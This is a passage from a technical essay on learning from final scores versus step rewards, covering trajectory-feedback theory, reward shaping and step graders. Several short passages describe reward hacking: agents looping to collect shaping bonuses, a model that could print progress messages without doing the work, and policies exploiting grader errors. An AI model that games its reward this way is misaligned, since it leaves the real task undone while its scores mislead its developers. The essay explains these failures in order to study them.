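| Final score, regression | 1 | about 50 | about 5,000 |
| Step scores, one call per step | 50 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Step scores, all from one call | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Final score, regression, noise once per evaluation | 1 | about 1 | about 150 |

Step scores need 99 times fewer attempts than the naive method. But if each step takes its own call, they need about half as many calls as the naive method and no fewer than regression on final scores. If the noise comes from the evaluator and enters once per call, separate step scores need over 30 times as many calls as regression. Step scores save a lot of evaluations only if the evaluator can return many scores in one call, for example by scoring each step of a solution as it reads.

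### Twenty choices that must all be right

Regression works in the first task because every choice changes the score a little. Now suppose an attempt consists of 20 yes/no choices and passes only if all 20 are right. A random attempt has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of passing, or about one in a million. Even a learner that never repeated a combination would need about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right one. Better analysis of the scores can't reduce this number, because each failure rules out only one combination.

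If the evaluator marks each choice right or wrong, the learner can find every answer from a single attempt by flipping the choices marked wrong. Even if each mark takes a separate call, the learner needs 20 calls instead of hundreds of thousands.

Less detailed feedback works almost as well. If the evaluator reports only the number of correct choices, the learner can change one choice at a time, see whether the count goes up or down, and know all the answers after at most 20 attempts. If the evaluator reports the first wrong choice, the learner fixes that choice and tries again. Its initial guess is wrong on about half the choices, so it fails about ten times on average before it succeeds.

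The count of correct answers and the pass/fail score both arrive at the end of the attempt. So the difficulty in this task comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, which counts every partial success as a failure, and a late score is not necessarily a problem.

### When totals are enough

Theorists have studied learning from final scores under the name *trajectory feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) proposed a model in which the learner sees every state it visited and every action it took, but only the sum of the rewards. The motivation was the effort and time that evaluation takes, since a person asked to score every moment of a car's driving might refuse or take too long.

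The method is regression, as in the first toy task. For each attempt, the learner counts how often it took each action in each state. The total score is the sum of each count times its unknown step reward, plus noise, so least squares can recover the step rewards from enough totals. The learner then plans with the estimated rewards and deliberately tries actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

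Efroni and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always following the best policy. When the learner knows how actions change the state, their best bound on regret grows as $SAH\sqrt{K}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the *horizon* (the number of steps in an attempt) and $K$ is the number of attempts. The average shortfall per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero, and a longer horizon slows learning, but not exponentially. The method with this bound is too slow to run in practice, and their practical versions have somewhat weaker guarantees. They also warn that a plain policy gradient can need exponentially many attempts in $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

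*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) extended the idea to problems with too many states to list. The learner has only a fixed set of past attempts. It uses half of them to fit a model of the step rewards, so that the predicted rewards in each attempt add up to the recorded total. It then uses the model to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and runs any standard algorithm that requires them.

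The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The total must be a sum of step rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The true reward function must be among the candidates the learner considers. And the old data must cover what a new policy would do. The measure of coverage is $C$, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the data does. With totals between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is then at most a constant times

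$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure.

$C$ compares single steps. In the fifty-choice task, a policy that always chooses yes takes each of its actions twice as often as the coin-tossing learner, so $C = 2$. But the learner matches that policy's whole attempt only once in $2^{50}$ tries, or about $10^{15}$. Many earlier analyses depended on the ratio for whole attempts, which made learning from totals look hopeless.

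It's not obvious that coverage of single steps should be enough, because a fitted reward model could be too high in the first half of an attempt and too low in the second, so that the errors cancel and every total looks right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors would show up in the totals if many attempts pass through the same intermediate state. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the learner got there, so the data combines many different beginnings with many different endings. If the errors varied much among the beginnings or among the endings, some of the totals would be wrong.

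They conclude that any gap between step rewards and final scores in practice probably comes from the algorithms' limitations. However, their theorem ignores polynomial factors in the horizon $H$, which can be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out the size of the gap. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, learning from final scores (the totals of those rewards) takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, and the paper proves that no method can do better in the worst case. The corresponding lower limit with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so learning from final scores takes $H$ times as many attempts, or 50 times as many when an attempt has 50 steps.

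The hard case in the proof is a chain with one state per step and two actions, much like the fifty-choice task. It requires no exploration, and the effects of actions are known, so the extra attempts are needed only because many rewards are combined into one number. But if each step reward takes its own evaluator call, $H^3$ attempts with $H$ calls each require $H^4$ calls in total. In the worst case, scoring each step separately therefore reduces the number of attempts but not the number of evaluations, which matches the tie in the table above.

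Ren and Xie also prove that when an attempt succeeds only if every step does, as in the twenty-choice task, any method that learns from a fixed set of attempts may need on the order of $2^H$ of them. This holds even when $C$ is at most 2 and actions have fully predictable effects. For 20 steps, their lower bound is more than 260,000 attempts to get the expected shortfall below 1/8.

### Exploring with only a final score

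A learner that collects its own attempts has a further problem, because its current beliefs decide what data it sees next. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning from final scores is still feasible for such a learner under two conditions. The first is *bounded coverability*, which means that some fixed mixture of situations and actions represents reasonably well what any of the learner's possible policies would do. The second is that the learner's function classes are rich enough to represent the true rewards and values. The learner then needs at most about $H$ times as many attempts as a standard algorithm with step rewards.

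Their algorithm chooses its reward model and value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high score. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which a learner that fits a reward model first and then plans with it stays stuck forever.

The example has two steps, and only the choice in the second matters. The first step is actually worth 0.20, and the second is worth 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. The learner also considers a false model in which the first step is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. Both models predict a total of 0.39 for B. A learner that happens to adopt the false model picks B and sees the total it expected, so it never tries A, which would have scored 0.40 and shown that the model was wrong. It loses only 0.01 per attempt, but more attempts at B will never correct the error. A score for the first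 step would rule out the false model immediately, because it would be 0.20 instead of the predicted 0.

Chen and colleagues also construct a class of problems in which step rewards are exponentially better, although each attempt has only two steps. The learner has to find a hidden direction in $d$-dimensional space. In the first step it guesses a direction and gets a higher reward the closer the guess is to the target, with a small bonus for an exact hit. In the second step, closeness lowers the reward by the same amount that it raised the first.

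The two parts that depend on closeness cancel in the total, leaving only the bonus. In the version used for the proof, the average total is about 0.78 for the right direction and 0.67 for every other one. A learner that sees only totals has to try the candidates more or less one by one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with $d$. With step rewards, it can tell how close each guess was, so about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough.

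This is consistent with the near-equivalence result because coverability is exponentially bad here. No fixed mixture of actions can represent all of the exponentially many directions well. The construction is artificial, but real tasks can have a similar structure when progress first requires setbacks. For example, a programmer who starts a necessary rewrite may break as many tests as the rewrite will eventually fix, and the overall score stays flat until the work is finished.

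### Which step rewards are safe to use

Developers without step rewards often estimate them by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. The success rate of the continuations after an action estimates that action's *Q-value*, the expected final score if a reference policy finishes the attempt from there. Subtracting the expected score just before the action gives the advantage.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step with its advantage preserves the best policy, whichever reference policy supplies the estimates. The reason is an identity from 2002. If $J$ is the expected final score, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is the reference policy, then

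$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^{\mu}(h_t, a_t)\right]$$

The advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to the improvement over the reference policy $\mu$. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, a policy that maximizes this average sum also maximizes the true score.

Q-values have no such guarantee, because they count the same expected reward again at every step. Suppose a task has two steps. In the first, the learner goes left or right. In the second, every action scores 0.6 if the learner went left. If it went right, a good action scores 1 and a bad one 0. The reference policy goes left, but would choose the bad action if it went right.

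| Plan | Final score | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then any action | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

A learner rewarded with Q-values goes left and gets only 0.6. Going left earns the expected 0.6 twice, while going right earns nothing for the first step because the reference policy would have wasted the opportunity. With advantages, the learner goes right, and the 0.4 it collects equals its improvement over the reference policy. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using Q-values can be at least a third of the maximum score, and they call the common practice of rewarding language models with Q-values theoretically incorrect.

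The proof for advantages assumes that the estimates are accurate in every situation a new policy might reach, and accurate estimates take many evaluations. The segment credits that Singh and colleagues used performed worse than plain GRPO, even though they estimated advantages, the kind of credit the proof covers. A developer can also train a step grader to predict such values, which reuses the same evaluations across more training but adds the grader's errors.

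### How many scores per attempt

A developer can divide each attempt into segments and have each segment scored, a middle ground between one score per attempt and one per step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that how much the number of segments matters depends on the kind of score.

In one version of their model, the evaluator reports the sum of the rewards in each segment, with some noise from every step. Here the number of segments makes almost no difference to the best achievable regret. In the other version, the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a thumbs up becomes more likely as the segment's total reward rises. Here regret contains a factor of

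$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of segments and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single step can have. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size.

The exponential comes from the sigmoid function, the S-shaped curve that turns a segment's total reward into the probability of a thumbs up. A segment worth 8 points gets a thumbs up 99.97% of the time, and one worth 10 points gets it 99.995% of the time, so an evaluator would have to judge thousands of segments before the difference showed. Segments worth 0 and 1 are much easier to tell apart, because they get a thumbs up 50% and 73% of the time. A yes/no score carries the most information when the answer is hard to predict, and short segments keep it hard to predict by keeping the totals small.

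An earlier analysis, *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), gave a bound polynomial in the horizon and several other quantities for a learner that receives one yes/no label per attempt. That learner had a different goal, to maximize the probability of a positive label, so the two sets of bounds are not directly comparable.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, found the same pattern in problems with very many states, where each reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their lower bound for yes/no scores, when the learner knows the effects of its actions, grows as

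$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\sqrt{Km}$$

This lets us estimate the best number of segments per evaluation, which the theorems do not address directly. If each segment takes one evaluator call, the bound implies that the number of calls needed to reach a given average shortfall grows as $m^2\exp(H r_{\max}/m)$. For an attempt with 20 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, going from one segment to two cuts the number of calls by a factor of about 5,500. Ten segments need the fewest calls, and scoring all 20 steps separately takes about 1.5 times as many. These figures come from a worst-case bound and ignore constants, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that when scores are yes/no, a few per attempt can be far better than one, while scoring every step may be more than the learner needs.

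For sums, the same reasoning favours a single score per attempt, because extra segments add calls without improving the bound. This applies to the hardest problems of a given size. The fifty-choice task is easier because each step depends on only one unknown, and step scores did reduce the number of attempts there.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a learner could do better by choosing where to cut each attempt instead of using equal segments. They found no substantial benefit, and equal segments gave the best guarantee. They note this could be a limitation of their proof technique. Their model also has no natural boundaries, such as the end of a subtask, where a human evaluator might find it easier to judge.

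### Why sparse rewards can still be slow

Language models often need a huge number of attempts to learn from final scores. This is consistent with these theorems, because the models and algorithms in use fall outside the favourable conditions in several ways.

The most important of these is coverage. In a robot task, thousands of different attempts can pass through the same position, which lets Jia and colleagues separate the value of an attempt's beginning from the value of its ending. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a state again. Jia and colleagues point out that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole attempts.

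Suppose the best policy writes only successful answers, in the same proportions as the current model. It then produces each of them $1/p$ times as often as the current model does, where $p$ is the pass rate, so $C = 1/p$. At a pass rate of 50%, $C$ is 2 and the theorem is encouraging. At one success in 100,000 attempts, $C$ is 100,000, and the guarantee still holds but allows for a very large number of attempts.

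The form of the reward matters in a similar way. A pass/fail result for a mathematical proof or a program is usually closer to the twenty-choice task than to the fifty-choice one, because one wrong step can make the whole attempt fail. A developer can always write such a result as a sum of step rewards in which every reward but the last is zero. But the last reward then depends on the entire attempt, so the state has to include all of it, which brings back the coverage problem.

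Pretraining makes all-or-nothing tasks much easier to learn than in the worst case. If a model gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.5, it passes about once in a million attempts. At 0.8 per step it passes 1.2% of the time, at 0.9 it passes 12%, and at 0.95 it passes 36%. Final scores can therefore work well for a model that is fairly reliable at each step and fail completely for one that is somewhat less reliable. Step scores help the weaker model most, provided the evaluator can judge its unfinished work.

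The algorithms differ too. The favourable theorems rely on regression over all past attempts, or on a search for the most promising explanation of them. GRPO does neither, and it normally discards each attempt after a few updates, so it resembles the naive estimate in the fifty-choice task. Better algorithms could in principle recover some of the lost information without extra evaluations. But the algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large neural networks. A simplified version avoids this difficulty, but only for tasks where actions have fully predictable effects. Generating text is such a task, since each new token is added to the text so far, but the coverage problem remains.

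A favourable theorem can still allow slow learning. Under a result that holds "up to polynomial factors in the horizon", two methods can count as equivalent even if one needs 50 times as many attempts. If each token counts as a step, one factor of the horizon is 10,000 for a 10,000-token answer. The practical penalty is probably much smaller because most of those tokens hardly affect the outcome, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

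In a controlled experiment on logical reasoning, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the share of the reward that depended on matching the steps of a reference solution, with the rest depending on the final answer. When the whole reward came from the final answer, both training recipes tested made the model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring the likely cause of an observation) than it had been after pretraining. Giving the steps a weight of just 20% restored performance and kept it stable. Slow credit assignment alone would not make a model worse, so the final-answer reward was probably also reinforcing faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Scoring the steps took no expert time, because the tasks were artificial and came with reference solutions.

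## Step rewards that keep the goal and step rewards that change it

Adding step rewards to a final score, which researchers call *reward shaping*, changes what the learner is trained to maximize. The behaviour that earns the most under the new rewards may no longer be the best at the task. Let $R$ be the task's own reward and $F$ the extra reward for moving from one state to the next. When does every policy that maximizes the expected total of $R + F$ also maximize the expected total of $R$?

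It is easy to choose step rewards that change the goal. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, drew about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the intended behaviour the best one. Developers don't choose rewards at random, but bonuses that look sensible can also favour the wrong behaviour.

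### A bonus for riding towards the target

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic example of a step reward that changes the goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal.

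*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simplified version of the bicycle example with numbers. The bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move along the row subtracts 1 point, and the move into the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, someone adds a bonus of 3 points for each move forward along the row.

A move forward now earns $-1 + 3 = 2$ points and a move back earns $-1$, so going forward and back earns 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it was. Riding straight to the goal earns $2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106$. One extra loop on the way raises the total to 107, a hundred loops raise it to 206, and a bicycle that loops forever without reaching the goal collects points without limit.

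Discounting can hide the fault. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, each reward counts for 1% less than it would have one move earlier. Looping forever is then worth about 51 points and the direct ride about 103, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.999$, looping is worth about 501 points and the ride only about 106, so the best policy is to loop. A bonus that does no harm in a short task can therefore still cause failure in a long one.

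DeepMind (2020) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where a bonus for hitting green blocks along the track let the agent get more reward by going in circles than by finishing the race. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it touches the ball repeatedly without trying to score.

Giving each bonus only once stops the learner from looping to collect it again, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which attempts the learner prefers. Suppose one plan passes a milestone and succeeds 60% of the time, while another skips the milestone and succeeds 80% of the time. If success is worth 1 point and the milestone is worth 0.3, the first plan averages 0.9 points and the second 0.8, so the learner chooses the plan that succeeds less often.

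### Rewards that cancel out

These faults disappear if the learner has to pay its bonuses back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to arrange this. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

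$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an attempt with $T$ moves, discounting each one as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the attempt started and not on anything the learner did. Every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. (In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.)

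If the four positions in the bicycle example have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now earns $-1 - 3 = -4$. A loop therefore totals $-2$, as it did before the bonus was added. The last move earns $100 - 9 = 91$, so the direct ride totals $2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97$, also the same as before the bonus.

The requirement that the potential be zero in the final state is easy to overlook. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a dead end beside it has a potential of 9 because it is so close. If that potential isn't set to zero when an attempt ends there, the attempt keeps the 9 points, while one that reaches the goal gets only 1. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential also has to be zero when a time limit cuts an attempt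 short. A developer can revise the potential function during training without breaking the guarantee, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one task. A developer who knows more about the task may still be able to use other forms safely. The advantages in the previous section have this form on average, with the reference policy's expected score as the potential.

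### Same goal, very different speeds

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the learner finds it any sooner. Consider a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 10. The learner starts in cell 0, the goal is cell 10, each move subtracts 1 point, and there is no discounting. The only possible move from cell 0 is to the right.

One potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it rises as the learner gets closer. A second, for comparison, is the distance itself, which rises as the learner moves away. Suppose an untrained learner picks the move with the higher immediate reward 80% of the time, and chooses between the two moves with equal probability when their rewards are equal.

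| Potential | Move right | Move left | Direct route | Route with one step back | Average moves to first reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −10 | −12 | 100 |
| Minus the distance | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | about 16 |
| The distance | −2 | 0 | −20 | −22 | about 932,000 |

In every row, the direct route beats the route with one step back by 2 points, so the goal is the same. But compared with no potential, the learner reaches it about six times sooner with the helpful potential and takes over 9,000 times longer with the misleading one. If someone has to check after each move whether the task is complete, the number of moves is also the number of evaluations.

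A real learner would discover after a few trips back and forth that each one loses 2 points, so it would escape sooner than the last row suggests. But *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Parr calls the damage limited because the best policy stays the same. That is true of where the learner eventually ends up, but the developer still pays for each evaluation along the way.

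Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that, given the same experience, a Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The potential therefore acts as a starting guess. It provides no extra information from the evaluator, and it saves evaluations only to the extent that the developer already knew something useful about the task.

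An obvious choice of potential is the score the best policy would get from each state. In a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues approximated this score as minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole task. This is a safe way to give partial credit for stages, because all of that credit is subtracted at the end.

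Even an ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so that each best move had a reward of exactly zero and every other move had a negative reward. With initial estimates of 1 or −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Estimates of 1 made every untried action look better than those already tried, so the learner had to try them all. With estimates of −1, it kept repeating poor moves because whatever it tried first looked better than the alternatives. It converged quickly with initial estimates of zero, and more steadily with 0.01. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which has a similar effect to choosing better initial estimates.

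Denser rewards can slow learning even when they keep the goal the same. Sowerby and colleagues trained a Q-learner on a chain of 60 states, with a penalty of 1 point per step and a reward of 1 at the end. When they made every third state a subgoal, with a penalty of only 0.7, the best policy stayed the same but learning was slower. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked much better than constant ones.

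### What happens under GRPO

Potential-based rewards act differently in the policy-gradient methods used on language models. If the learner credits each action with its undiscounted reward-to-go, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. With a single final score $R$, the action at step $t$ therefore receives credit $R - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential acts as a state-dependent baseline, and a good one makes the update less noisy.

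In plain GRPO, even that benefit disappears. All attempts at a task start from the same prompt, so the shaping rewards add the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The potential has an effect only if the developer credits steps separately.

*TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, uses a reward close to potential-based shaping. Its potential is the evaluator's score for a trial answer, and it rewards the change in that score between two points in the attempt. Each trial answer needs its own evaluation, so this potential raises the number of evaluator calls per attempt, unlike one based on distance in a grid. *TACO* presents the shaping theorem as support for the design but does not claim that the whole training procedure preserves the optimum, because the method applies the reward under GRPO's group normalization and its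 trial answers only approximate a state's true value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists reward normalization and the reuse of old experience among the features of modern training under which the classical guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

### Partial credit for programs that fail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used step rewards that do not come from a potential. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to write programs for competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Each program has to load the data, train a model and predict labels for a test set. The natural reward is the score on that test set, but then a program that fails while saving its predictions gets the same reward as one that can't load the data.

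Their solution is to record how far each program got. Before a program runs, a language model inserts print statements at up to seven points:

- packages imported
- data loaded
- model defined
- training loss computed
- model trained
- test loss computed
- test labels predicted

A failed program gets −10 points plus 0.1 for each of these messages that appears in its output. A program that produces a valid submission gets its true score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

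A failed program can therefore earn at most −9.3, so any valid program beats it by more than 8 points. The credits hardly matter unless every program in a batch fails, in which case they are the only thing that distinguishes one failure from another. Valid programs keep their true scores, so the credits can't change how they rank against each other.

The −10 penalty is more likely to change the goal than the credits are. Suppose one style of program scores 0.66 but crashes one time in a hundred, and another always scores 0.64. If a crash counted as zero, the first style would average 0.65 and be better. With crashes at about −9.5, it averages 0.56, and the learner should prefer the second. A developer may want this from a system that gets only one try. But Yang and colleagues report the best score among 128 programs, which a few crashes don't lower.

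A frozen copy of the original Qwen model inserts the messages, rather than the agent in training. If the agent inserted its own messages, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading any. The frozen copy can't learn to do this because training doesn't update it. The agent could presumably still collect the credit if it happened to print the same phrases itself, since the credit depends on matching text in the program's output, but the ceiling of −9.3 limits what it could gain.

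After training, the small model's best programs beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that Yang and colleagues prompted but did not train, by an average of 22% over 12 competitions. That figure reflects the whole system, which also corrects a bias towards fast programs. Fast programs finish more often in a given time and so contribute more updates, so the system multiplies each update by the program's running time. Without this correction, training on one task settled on a simple model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs could do better. The system also asks the agent to improve its earlier solutions half the time, which raised scores by an average of 8%.

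The evidence for partial credit comes from three competitions, where average scores rose sooner with the messages than without them. On an image task, one of the training runs without them never produced a valid program. Yang and colleagues do not report how many program runs the messages saved, but every update used 128 programs with or without them, so reaching a given score in fewer updates means fewer program runs. The messages come from runs that have to happen anyway, and the extra computation is one pass of a small language model per program.

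The method assumes that the stages are known in advance and that reaching a later stage is a sign of progress. It also hasn't been shown to help a model that never succeeds, because Yang and colleagues chose only competitions where the untrained model could produce at least one valid program in 128 attempts.

### Learning step rewards from past successes

Where nobody can list the stages in advance, a learner might infer them from its own record. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do this for robots. Their method sorts past attempts into successes and failures, and rewards the robot for doing what it did in the successes. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ is

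$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{\hat{w}^+_h(s,a)}{\hat{w}^-_h(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the ordinary sparse reward, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. $\hat{w}^+_h$ is the fraction of successful attempts that took this action in this state at step $h$, and $\hat{w}^-_h$ is the same fraction for failures. The logarithm is positive if the action was more common in successes. The clip keeps it between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. An action that has not been tried in that state gets the lowest value, $-\beta$.

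This is not a potential-based reward, but Tsao and colleagues prove that it preserves the best policy if actions have fully predictable effects. Their argument compares states from which success is still possible with states from which it is not:

1. If success is no longer possible, no successful attempt can ever have passed through the state at that step. Every action there gets the lowest bonus, so with $n$ steps left the learner earns exactly $-\lambda\beta n$, whatever it does.
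2. If success is still possible, the learner can earn 1 for succeeding, and its bonuses over $n$ steps can't add up to less than $-\lambda\beta n$.
3. Succeeding is therefore always worth at least 1 point more than entering a state from which success is impossible, so a policy that maximizes the new reward always succeeds when it can.

The proof holds for any collection of past attempts, however small, because in a deterministic environment one success proves that the same actions will work again. This reasoning fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and has succeeded in six of ten attempts, while action B succeeds 50% of the time and has succeeded in its only attempt. B has never appeared in a failure, so it gets the maximum bonus, which is worth 1 point with the settings in the main simulations ($\lambda = 0.05$ and a clip of 20). B then earns 1.5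 on average and A about 0.59, even though A succeeds more often. More attempts at B would correct the mistake, but each one requires another evaluation.

Real robots rarely return to exactly the same state, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell actions in successful attempts from actions in failed ones, and calculate the ratio from its output. The proof covers exact counts but not classifier errors, which a policy might learn to exploit, as can happen with other learned graders.

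The method needs one evaluation per attempt, the same as an ordinary sparse reward. In a test with $\pi_0$, a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, it reached 90% success in roughly half as many environment steps as training on the sparse reward alone. These results are averages over four simulated tasks on which the model initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. If attempts were about equally long under both methods, the method also needed roughly half as many success labels. This comparison excludes a preliminary search for good settings, including $\lambda$, which would require more evaluations on a real robot.

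In the experiments on a real robot arm, a person labeled each attempt. The method passed 80% success on all three tasks (moving a toy ear of corn into a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth). Training on the sparse reward alone failed to improve the policy on the first two, so there is no ratio to calculate for them. Each result is an average of only 20 test attempts.

Failed attempts were useful too. In one simulated task, Tsao and colleagues replaced some of the failed attempts in the comparison set with successful ones, and the more they replaced, the more slowly the robot learned. A developer who keeps only the successes therefore discards useful data from evaluations that have already been run.

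In another set of experiments, the robot learned from scratch using 200 human demonstrations. The new method did no better than GAIL, an older method that rewards resemblance to the demonstrations without checking whether an attempt succeeded. On those simple tasks, the demonstrations made the evaluator unnecessary during training, although people still had to provide the demonstrations.

Like other step scores calculated only from pass/fail results, the method needs at least one success to learn from. Tsao and colleagues suggest trying it on language models as a next step but have not done so. Two texts soon stop sharing states, so exact counts would give almost no information about a new attempt, and any saving would depend on how well the classifier generalizes from one text to another.

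## Grading the steps: human labels and learned graders

Tsao and colleagues' classifier learned to score steps from the success or failure of whole attempts. A developer can also collect labels for individual steps and train a model to predict them. This model is a *step grader*, which the literature calls a process reward model. Building one requires evaluations, but it can then score every step of every new attempt without calling the evaluator again.

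A step grader usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer trains it to read a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, then output one token meaning "correct" or "incorrect". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built one from OpenAI's GPT-4. A single pass over a solution gives a probability that each step is correct, and they multiply these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. If the grader gives one of those steps 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.06.

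### What human labels cost

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected step labels for school-level word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. All earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. The team discarded about 20% of the data because the annotators agreed too little or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems.

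Collecting the labels took less work than their number suggests. A person who reads a solution up to its first mistake labels every step on the way, so the 800,000 labels came from about 75,000 evaluations, roughly 11 labels each. Lightman and colleagues also point out that, without an answer key, a person has to look for mistakes to judge whether a solution is correct. Reporting where the mistake is then takes little extra work, and $k$ in the cost model stays at 1. With an answer key, a program can mark the final answer for almost nothing, so human reading is an added expense. Both teams used problems with answer keys, which made the results easy to measure, but human step labels are least useful on such problems.

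Neither count includes all of the expense. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test, and they kept mixing in test questions afterwards. In an early phase, labelers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own, and they spent a lot of time supervising long, unproductive solutions. The team then gave labelers finished solutions and let them stop at the first mistake.

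It also mostly sent labelers solutions that the current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the grader must have missed a mistake in each of them. In a smaller simulation, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling randomly chosen solutions.

### Labels from repeated continuations

*MM-PRM* (2025), a project that trained a step grader for mathematics problems with images, describes human labeling as costly and hard to scale. The usual automatic substitute is to stop a solution after some step, have a model finish it $m$ times, and count how many of the endings reach the right answer. The fraction $\hat{p}$ that succeed becomes the step's label. If the true chance of success from that point is $p$, the standard error of the label is

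$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

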